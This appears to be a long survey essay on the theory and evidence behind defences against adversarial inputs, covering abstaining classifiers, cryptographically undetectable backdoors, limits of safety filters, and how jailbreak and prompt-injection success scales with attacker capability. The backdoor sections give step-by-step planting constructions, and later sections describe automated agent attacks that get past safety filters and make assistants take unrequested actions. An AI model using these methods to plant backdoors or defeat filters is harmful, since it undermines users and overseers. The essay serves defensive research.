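Suppose the boundary passes through the origin and every input has length 1. The answer depends on the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The learner asks about many random points, flips the sign of those labelled "no", and averages them to get an estimate $\hat w$ of $w$. If $\hat w$ is within $\gamma/3$ of $w$, then $\hat w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x$ differ by at most $\gamma/3$ for every input. Whenever $|\hat w\cdot x|\ge2\gamma/3$, the two must have the same sign, so the learner can safely answer. It then transforms the inputs too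 close to the boundary so that a reasonable share of them move away from it, and repeats this until few training inputs are left.

If the estimates are accurate enough, which happens with high probability, this learner is right on every input it accepts and doesn't need a test batch. For halfspaces, it is a complete defence that still answers on nearly all ordinary inputs. But it must be able to ask for the correct label of any point. For images, most of these points would look like noise, and a person asked to label one as a cat or a dog would have no right answer.

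Another approach is to assume that the training inputs follow a known, convenient distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient PQ algorithms of this kind, and its guarantees also hold when an attacker picks individual inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended them to more complicated rules. Its learner first trains a classifier $\hat f$ that outputs 0 or 1. It then looks for a polynomial $p$ for which the average of $\hat f(x)|p(x)|$ is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs. Test inputs where this quantity is unusually high must cause this gap, so the learner rejects them and searches again. It does the same with $1-\hat f$ to cover inputs that the classifier labels 0. Each step removes a much larger share of test inputs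 than of training inputs, so the total loss of ordinary inputs stays small.

Earlier filters compared only the inputs. Including the classifier's answers makes the comparison more informative and, for several classes of rules, reduces the running time exponentially. One of these classes, a standard test case in learning theory, contains rules that answer "yes" when all the conditions in at least one of several lists hold. However, the theorem for this class assumes that each training input is a string of independent, fair coin flips, which is very different from photographs or text.

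### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems can't wait to collect a batch of inputs before answering. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a version in which inputs arrive one at a time. At each step, an attacker either lets an ordinary input through or inserts one of their own. The learner answers or abstains, then finds out the right answer. Every mistake counts against the learner, but abstaining does so only when the input was ordinary.

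If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can do remarkably well. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, keep track of the set $V$ of rules that fit every answer so far. They measure the remaining uncertainty by

$$\Theta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V)$$

where $\rho_k(V)$ is the probability that the rules in $V$ can label $k$ random ordinary inputs in every possible way, and $\beta$ is a number the designer chooses. For each new input, the learner calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no". It abstains if both amounts are large, and otherwise gives the answer that would leave more. A mistake then leaves at most three quarters of the uncertainty. Since $\Theta$ starts no higher than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, the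 number of mistakes is at most

$$\frac{d\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}$$

The learner abstains on an ordinary input with probability at most $2/\beta$. If $d=2$ and both the number of inputs and $\beta$ are one million, the learner makes at most 96 mistakes and rejects at most two ordinary inputs on average, no matter how many inputs the attacker inserts.

It is unrealistic to know the distribution exactly, and the guarantee is much weaker without that knowledge. Over $T$ inputs, Yu and Blanchard achieved about $T^{3/4}$ mistakes and a similar number of false rejections, against an attacker who must choose all the inserted inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues reduced both to about $\sqrt{dT}$ and proved that this balance is the best possible. For a million inputs and $d=2$, that is about 1,400 mistakes and 1,400 false rejections, ignoring constants. Blanchard and colleagues also have comparable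 results against an attacker who reacts to the learner's earlier answers, but only for linear classifiers and some other classes, not for every class with a finite VC dimension.

In all these results, the learner receives the correct answer afterwards, at least whenever it has made a prediction. This feedback comes naturally in some settings, such as Blanchard and colleagues' example of a processor that predicts which branch a program will take, where the actual branch is soon known. But a content filter would need a person to check its decisions.

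### Agents that know when to stop

An agent's early mistakes can lead it into situations it has never seen, so it may need to stop partway through a task. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. The learner has full demonstrations from a training environment. Its records from the test environment include the situations the expert passed through but not the expert's actions.

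The learner trains one policy for the agent to follow and selects a few others as validators. All of them fit the demonstrations, but the learner chooses the validators to disagree with the main policy in the test environment before that policy departs from what the expert would do. The agent stops at the first disagreement. For deterministic policies, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the length of the task if the total loss over a task is bounded and the same policy applies at every step.

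The team tested an approximate version on a simulated pendulum task, a walking robot and three Atari games, with an expert taking over whenever the agent stopped. They measured how far these takeovers closed the performance gap between the copied policy and the expert in the changed environment.

| Task | Change in the test environment | Gap closed | Training-environment episodes handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
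| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Walking robot | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

These results support the general approach more than the particular way of choosing validators. The method clearly beat a randomly chosen committee of policies only in the pendulum task, and the simpler alternatives did about as well in the other four. Stopping also helped little when a change didn't lead to unfamiliar situations. After a single shove at the start of a walk, the method closed none of the gap, because the later situations looked like those in training. None of the changes came from an attacker trying to avoid disagreement among the validators.

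### What the guarantees require

The guarantees for arbitrary inputs require the true rule to belong to a known class small enough to learn. Nobody knows such a class for "harmful text". A neural network can represent very complicated rules, but its VC dimension $d$ is correspondingly large. If $d$ is a million, an error rate of 1% requires about 10 billion labelled examples and a test batch of similar size, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

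The guarantee weakens quickly if even the best rule in the class makes some errors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when this rule errs on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no learner can always keep both its error rate and its false rejection rate below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is about 3.5% when $\eta$ is 1%.

The labelling rule also has to stay the same between training and use. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of US law on illegal images, under which legality depends only on the image, so the rule is fixed unless the law changes. Whether a chatbot should answer a question may depend on who is asking and why, so the same text can have different correct labels and no rule based on the text alone is always correct.

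Waiting for a batch suits some uses better than others. A platform could check each day's images at night and remove the ones it should have blocked. Doctors could still benefit from learning that last month's scans included a cluster unlike anything in the training data, as the first COVID-19 scans would have been. Waiting suits a chatbot less well, because it can't take back dangerous instructions after somebody has read them.

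An attacker can also cause many refusals. If they only send extra inputs of their own, this does little harm, because the theorem limits how many ordinary inputs the classifier refuses along with them. An attacker who can alter other people's inputs does more harm, since each altered input may be refused. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) assigns a fixed loss to each refusal and shows that the extra loss is at most that amount times the share of hostile inputs. If a refusal counts as a tenth of an error and the attacker controls 30% of the inputs, the extra loss is at most equivalent to a 3% error rate. For a self-driving car in fast traffic, a refusal could be as harmful as an error, and refusing would then offer no protection.

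A classifier can also refuse people who have done nothing wrong. Commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph have been much less accurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training photographs showed mostly light-skinned people. A classifier that abstained on unfamiliar faces would make fewer errors but refuse to serve people with dark skin more often. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method in such cases and recommend collecting more representative data or not using machine learning at all.

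## Why testing cannot show that a defence is complete

Suppose a developer runs a defended system on a million randomly chosen ordinary inputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about three in a million. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails on at most about three in a million such inputs. At the same confidence, $n$ tests without a failure give a limit of about $3/n$, so establishing a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion tests.

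This limit holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the tests and the developer recognises every failure. It does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses, and an attacker needs only one that fails. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which makes about $10^{7398}$ possible images. Even if the developer drew the million tests uniformly at random from all of them, the limit would still allow more than $10^{7392}$ failing images.

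A directed search can find rarer failures, but finding none shows only that one search method failed. Such searches failed against most of the twelve language-model defences that adaptive attacks later broke. For some models, cryptographers have proved that no practical test can show that a defence is complete, even if the test chooses each input based on earlier results or also examines the system's parameters.

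*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide loan applications. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have planted a backdoor, so that a tiny change to the requested amount gets any application approved, and the company could sell that trick to applicants.

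### A backdoor that passes every efficient test

The simplest version uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each group. It then adds a small circuit to the model that counts the non-negative numbers in each group. If every count matches the choice for its group, the circuit overrides the model's answer.

With $n$ groups, an input chosen without knowledge of the secret pattern triggers the circuit with probability $2^{-n}$. For 40 groups, that is about one in a trillion, so a million random tests have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the backdoor. Someone who knows the pattern can trigger the circuit from any starting input by changing the sign of at most one number per group, plus one more number to select the answer.

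The checksum has an obvious weakness, which is that anyone who reads the circuit learns the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace it with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a private key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine ones. The backdoor works like this:

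1. The company generates a pair of keys and builds the public one into the model.
2. The modified model reads each input as three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$ that names an answer, and a short stretch $\sigma$ that might contain a signature.
3. If $\sigma$ is a valid signature of $w$ and $y$, the model gives the answer that $y$ names. Otherwise it answers exactly as the original model would.
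4. The holder of the private key can take any input, choose an answer, and write the matching signature into the short stretch. The main content stays the same.

If $h$ is the original model and $\tilde h$ the modified one, then

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find a difference. No efficient tester can do that, even one that can read the whole model. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all cryptography needs this assumption. The construction works for any classifier.

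Suppose the original model were a complete defence against small perturbations. The modified model would fail on some input close to each ordinary input, but the two models would still give identical results on every feasible test. Passing those tests therefore can't show that a defence is complete.

A buyer who inspects the model might notice the signature checker, even without being able to trigger it. Further training may not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten, at a similar size, so that gradient descent on any loss function leaves the network unchanged. But a buyer who tried to train such a network would probably become suspicious when it didn't change.

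### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that survives inspection of the weights, but only for much simpler networks. One kind, called a random Fourier feature network, has a single hidden layer and computes

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random from a bell curve and never changes them. Training adjusts only the weights $w_i$.

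A malicious trainer draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". It looks like the bell curve in every direction except one secret direction, along which the points gather in thin, evenly spaced layers. So for some secret vector $k$, every $g_i\cdot k$ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of their sum, so the answer flips.

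The trainer uses the client's own data and otherwise follows the prescribed method. Assuming that certain problems about lattices are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with access to all the weights and data. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

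This result also limits verifiers. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network against changes as large as $k$. If an efficient one certified a noticeable fraction of the honest networks, it could tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore reject nearly every honest network of this kind, including any that are perfectly robust. The certified image classifiers described earlier don't contradict this, because their developers trained all the layers to make verification easier.

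Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries, so planting it evidently takes no special cryptographic software. They compared the weights and behaviour of backdoored and clean networks and found no detectable difference. These results can't confirm that the backdoor is undetectable, because a test they didn't try might have found it, and they did not attempt to reproduce the proof of hardness.

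The failure in this construction is also less hidden than it first appears. Anyone who has both an altered input and the original can subtract the original to get $k$. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an attacker without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial inputs for these networks. A good search would therefore show that the network was vulnerable, though not that somebody had tampered with it.

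### Deep networks and flaws that nobody planted

Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* described deep networks as the big open question after the 2022 work. Training a deep network normally adjusts every layer, which might wash out a pattern hidden in the initial random numbers. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks that meet three conditions:

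- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that training never changes, and it turns $n$ numbers into a much smaller number $m$.
- In the remaining layers, small changes can't have very large effects and large changes can't have very small ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the colour values in an image file.

Here the key holder can make a large change to an input that barely affects the network's output. The usual flaw is the opposite, in that a small change alters the output. This could be harmful in a system that is supposed to detect large differences, for example one that compares new images with a list of banned ones.

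To plant the flaw, the trainer chooses a secret list $z$ of $+1$s and $-1$s and draws the matrix $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x+z$ as for $x$. Adding a multiple of $z$ makes a bigger visible change with little effect on the output.

Unlike the 2022 backdoors, which are undetectable only to testers with limited computing power, this one is nearly undetectable even to testers with unlimited computing power. If the network's first layer reduces $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers, a test's probability of flagging a backdoored network can exceed its probability of flagging an honest one by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$. With 10,000 inputs reduced to 100 numbers, this margin is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. A test that flags 5% of honest networks would then flag at most about 15% of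 backdoored ones.

An unlimited test can't do better, because honestly drawn matrices contain such lists too. Under the same lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm can find one or even come close. Honestly trained networks of this class therefore treat some pairs of inputs as almost identical, although nobody planted those pairs and no feasible search would find them. Such a network is not completely defended against this kind of failure. Like a good password, it is protected only by the difficulty of the search, and only if the person who drew the matrix didn't keep a key.

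Bogdanov and colleagues tried the idea on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted list gave an output of length about $10^{-10}$, while the best results from three search methods ranged from 0.03 to 0.13. They also planted a backdoor in a small network for pictures of clothing. A simple classifier built on top of that network was about 89% accurate. The theorem does not cover these demonstrations, because a test with unlimited computing power could detect a flaw this strong in a network this small. The team thinks it plausible that efficient tests would still fail but has no proof.

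The three conditions exclude most networks in use. Developers usually train the first layer, and an ordinary classifier with ten outputs would probably break the second condition because it compresses its internal values into ten numbers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a backdoor for more typical image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this backdoor resisted several defences applied after training, but it lacks their guarantee against testers with unlimited computing power.

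### Removing a flaw without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Team member Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 research, compared this to using hand sanitiser, which works whether or not a person's hands are dirty.

The team's procedure, which they call immunisation, is a variant of randomised smoothing that averages the model's scores on the noisy copies instead of counting votes. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and each score lies between −1 and 1, the averages $\tilde h(x)$ and $\tilde h(x')$ for any two inputs satisfy

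$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The constant $e\sqrt2$ is about 3.84, so an attacker must change the input by at least $0.52\sigma$ to move the score from 1 to −1. This bound holds for any model, even one built by a malicious company. A smaller change can still flip the sign of a score that is already close to zero.

The averaging blurs the model's answers, and the theorem limits the added error only if the right answer changes smoothly from one input to the next. The averaging can also require many runs of the model. By the paper's bound, estimating an average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence can take about 740 runs for each input.

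The larger problem is choosing $\sigma$. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes, which let a message survive some damage, could help a planted signature survive the noise. Immunisation therefore addresses backdoors that use small perturbations but does not protect against arbitrary inputs.

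A client could instead check the training. Cryptographic methods let a company prove that it ran a particular program correctly. The client would also have to supply the random numbers, or have several independent servers generate them together, since the random numbers alone can carry a backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach also works only if the client knows exactly what the program should be, so it doesn't help a client who needs the company's expertise.

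### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter usually has to be much smaller than the model it guards to be practical to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that small can work.

Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. The filter's developer can experiment with the model but can't see inside it, and the filter must accept nearly all prompts from some varied source of harmless ones. For any such source, there is a model and a supply of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve. Roughly, the model runs long enough to recover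 what a prompt conceals, but the filter doesn't.

Letting a filter read the answer as well as the prompt doesn't always help. For every language model, there is another with a similar running time whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This holds even for filters that use more computing power than the model. However, the mathematical construction includes the standard of harm, which the filter has no access to. A developer who can describe the forbidden content, as Anthropic does for chemical weapons, has an easier task.

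Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may be contrived, but argue that flaws that looked artificial have led to real attacks before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The substitute-term attacks on Anthropic's early filters are a closer parallel, since they also relied on the model decoding something the filter did not detect.

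The theorems cover only filters that work from outside the model. Anthropic's later probe reads the protected model's internal values, so it can use the results of computation too large for it to do itself. This avoids the assumption on which the main proof depends, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe catches everything.

### The geometric argument

Some failures may be unavoidable even if nobody planted them and the defender has unlimited computing power. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed this for certain kinds of data, generalising the earlier result about concentric spheres.

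In a space with many dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to the edge of any region that covers half of it. Take a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and a classifier that must give every point a label. At least one class gets no more than half of the surface. A random point from this class is either misclassified already or within a distance $\epsilon$ of a point with a different label, with probability at least

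$$1-V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

Here $V$ measures how concentrated the class is. It is 1 if the points are spread evenly over the whole sphere and 2 if they are spread evenly over half of it.

For $n=3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and $V=2$, all but about one in 3.7 million points have an error within a distance of 0.1. No training method can avoid this. But if the class is confined to less than about one seven-millionth of the surface, the formula gives no guarantee at that distance.

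Images lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, because each colour value has a minimum and a maximum. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for cubes, which also requires that the classes not be too concentrated. Photographs are extremely concentrated. In images with 3,072 colour values, even a class spread evenly over the lower half of every colour range would fill only $2^{-3072}$ of the cube. For such a class, with values scaled from 0 to 1, the paper's simpler formula guarantees nothing unless the attacker can move an image a straight-line distance of about 18, compared with the usual test limit of 0.5. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that real photographs vary in only about ten independent directions, which suggests that they are far more concentrated than this class.

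Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions, and gave an example of images for which extra dimensions don't reduce robustness. The theorem also assumes that a classifier must always choose a class. One that can abstain could leave a gap between classes, but it would then refuse some ordinary inputs. Adversarial inputs are therefore inevitable on some tasks, but the argument gives little reason to think that recognising photographs is one of them.

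### When a robust model exists but nobody can find it

A task may have a robust solution that takes too much computation to learn. Goldwasser and colleagues describe such tasks, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues constructed in 2019. An efficient program can learn to classify ordinary inputs in these tasks, and a program with unlimited computing power could learn a robust classifier from a reasonable number of examples. But no efficient program can learn a robust classifier, assuming that the problem behind the Gaussian pancakes is computationally hard. Any model that a developer could feasibly train for such a task would then have adversarial inputs, even if testing found none.

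The hardness results for learning to abstain, described earlier, are similar but apply to simpler rules. Both sets of proofs concern the hardest versions of a problem. Nobody has shown that telling cats from ships is hard in this way, and the steady gains on CIFAR-10 show that adversarial training can make some progress on natural images.

Computational hardness can also help the defender. In 2020, Sanjam Garg and colleagues constructed tasks in which the inputs carry digital signatures and the classifier checks them. Failing inputs may exist, but they are too hard to find because finding one would require forging a signature. These tasks are artificial and were designed to make this protection possible.

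### What the theorems imply for ordinary training

A sceptic can fairly object that these are worst cases or planted flaws. A company that trains its own model on trusted data has little reason to expect the model to contain a signature checker. The model in the filter theorem was constructed for a proof, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything similar.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also shows a limit on what an attacker can plant by tampering only with training data. The attacker wants a model to misbehave whenever its input satisfies a secret rule, and can only add training examples labelled according to that rule. If training on these examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the model can't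 learn it either, so the attack fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. With an easy secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This result is encouraging for one common form of attack, but it doesn't provide a test for completeness. The defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and someone who doesn't know a backdoor exists is unlikely to have any. The result also doesn't cover attackers who can alter the weights or choose the random numbers used in training, as the 2022 constructions require.

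The objection is weaker against the claim about testing. If a sound model and a flawed one would pass every feasible test equally often, passing doesn't change the odds that a model is flawed, however low they were to begin with. The company in the sceptic's example may be right to trust its model, but its confidence comes from knowing how it trained the model. That knowledge is good evidence that nobody planted a flaw, though much weaker evidence that training didn't introduce one by accident.

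Accidental flaws are common in practice. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem shows that honest training can leave flaws no feasible search would find, but it applies only to an unusual class of networks. For ordinary networks, experiments such as those on KataGo are better evidence. Retraining KataGo almost stopped the known attacks but left an older weakness that only a new search exposed.

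## Whether a more capable attacker would find the weaknesses that remain

An input that would make a system fail does no harm until the system receives it, so an incomplete defence may be good enough if no attacker can find its flaws. The argument that a more capable attacker would find them has three premises:

1. A trained defence leaves some failing inputs.
2. A more capable attacker finds failing inputs that a less capable one misses.
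3. A defender removes only the failures that its own search finds and its judges recognise.

Plenty of evidence already shows that failures remain. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reported no known case of a learned system for a non-trivial task withstanding a well-resourced attack, and adaptive attackers have since beaten most of the trained defences they seriously tried to break. It is less clear how much an attacker's ability matters, and whether a defender is bound to miss what the attacker finds.

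### The exchange between Wei Dai and Paul Christiano

Wei Dai and Christiano debated this question in 2016. Dai hoped that controlling AI would not require resistance to adversarial inputs at all. Christiano answered that it depends on the attacker. He would be happy with a system that withstood any attacker no smarter than the best AI that the available computing resources could produce. A powerful enough attacker can always break into the building where the computer is, and he found it easy to believe that a program smarter than the defender could always do something similar. He thought ordinary security flaws were a problem because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

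Dai did not see how limiting the attacker would help. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system: prove it secure, or find its flaws before an attacker does. A proof that used the limit would need a formal definition of "not smarter than the best AI", which seemed very hard to write. Searching for flaws could not protect against an attacker even slightly smarter than the searchers, because that attacker could find flaws they couldn't.

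Christiano replied that adversarial training was the only viable candidate, perhaps combined with filters and red teams, which are groups that attack a system on its developer's behalf. Dai objected that a red team's abilities limit the kinds of flaw it finds, and that another AI built with the same resources might have different abilities and find other kinds. He also pointed out that a person has to teach the red team what counts as a catastrophe, because nobody can define it formally. There will be catastrophes that this person can't recognise, or that the red team hasn't learned to recognise, and the best AI will eventually be able to cause them.

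Christiano hoped to make bad inputs steadily harder to find, using the idea he soon published as security amplification, but he did not claim to have a solution. He wanted a system that behaves acceptably, with high probability, on inputs from any source that is "sufficiently easy to sample from". He noted that this approach did not use his assumption that the attacker's ability is limited.

Assuming that the attacker is no better than the best available AI does help in one way, because the defender can build the same AI and have it attack first. Whether this is enough depends on how much each side can spend and how much the flaws found by two equally capable searches overlap. There was no data on this in 2016, but there is some now.

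### Attack success and the capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of language models. In each pair, one model tried to jailbreak the other, with up to 25 attempts at each forbidden request. The team first removed the attackers' safety training so that they would take part. It measured general ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

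An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Against a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models. If $a$ is the attacker's score, $t$ the target's score and $p$ the attack success rate, the team's formula is

$$\mathrm{logit}(p)=k\,\big(\mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(t)\big)+b$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a typical target, $k$ was 1.73 and $b$ was −0.79. The best attacker in the study scored about 62%. By this formula, it would succeed on 51% of requests against a target that scored 50%, on 31% against an equal, and on 9% against a target that scored 80%.

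The trend suggests that human testers will become less effective as models become more capable than they are, and that each new open model endangers older systems already in use. However, four early Llama models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse some harmless requests. A less capable defender can therefore resist a more capable attacker, at least against the four attack methods in the study. Better methods would raise attackers' success rates at every capability gap. An attacker's success was also more closely related to its scores in subjects such as psychology than to its scores in science and engineering, so general ability is only a rough guide to how well it will attack.

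A newer Google DeepMind study of prompt injection, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), shows more directly what a weaker search can miss. The attacker was a team of 16 AI agents that shared notes, and it succeeded if an assistant took a specified action unrelated to its user's request. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt.

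| Target | 150 attempts by Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon | 320 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |

Testing Gemini 4 Argon with only the weaker attackers would have revealed no failures. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. Human-written attacks from a public Gray Swan contest had also made the problem look almost solved, because they worked on recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time.

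Gemini 3.7 Flash was on average no better at attacking than Gemini 3.6 Flash, so attackers did not improve with every new model. The team also switched off the protections outside the Gemini models and mostly asked for harmless actions, which a model may resist less than dangerous ones. Even so, a weaker attacker's failed search was clearly poor evidence about what a stronger one would find.

AI agents can improve the attack methods too. In *Claudini* (2026), agents had access to more than 30 existing attack algorithms and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new ones. The best new algorithm got up to 80% of a set of dangerous requests past an OpenAI safety filter, compared with less than 50% for the existing methods. Another broke the larger version of Meta SecAlign every time, up from 82%, although the agents had developed it on unrelated models. Most of the progress came from recombining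 and tuning known methods. New ideas were rare, and agents without access to the existing algorithms did much worse. This supports the premise that better attackers find more weaknesses, but it is only weak evidence for Dai's worry that they will find entirely new kinds of flaw.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Defenders' models are becoming more capable too. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size alone makes a model harder to attack, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The answer depended on the task. When the models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. At detecting spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with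 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation overall, and they generalised somewhat better. The attacks used in training added a string at the end of the text. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the string came slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

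Howe and colleagues then found that the computation an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate grows roughly as $C^s$, where $C$ is the computation used for adversarial training. The exponent $s$ was less than 1 for every model size on the spam task. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the computation used for adversarial training would increase the computation an attacker needs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their computation would succeed more often.

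But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. This forecast is based on fairly small classifiers and one kind of defence. Howe and colleagues note that training against attacks on a model's internal activations takes less computation and might change the balance between attacker and defender.

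A defender can also let the model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on two OpenAI models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time grew, even without adversarial training for those tasks. There were important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust.

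The benefit also depends on what the attacker can see. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made models less robust if the attacker could read it. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 100% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden from the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in 92% when its reasoning was revealed.

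### Old flaws in heavily audited software

Conventional software provides a much larger test of whether a more capable attacker would find flaws that others missed, because experts have examined some programs for decades. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many were 10 or 20 years old, and one had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that the search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could know in advance which run that would be. By May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software.

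These findings strongly support the premise that a more capable searcher finds more. However, the model's advantage may have been speed and persistence rather than deeper insight. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox's developer Mozilla, reports that the model found 271 flaws in the browser, after an earlier Claude model had found 22. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, but few people have the skill, and the work takes them a long time.

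### Whether the flaws can run out

Mozilla concluded that defenders now have a chance to win. Attackers had an advantage because they could spend months of expert work on finding one flaw, while defenders had to find them all. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, this advantage shrinks. People also designed Firefox in modules they could reason about, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. "The defects are finite," Mozilla wrote, and it expects defenders to find them all. But it warned that AI could start writing code too complicated for people to understand.

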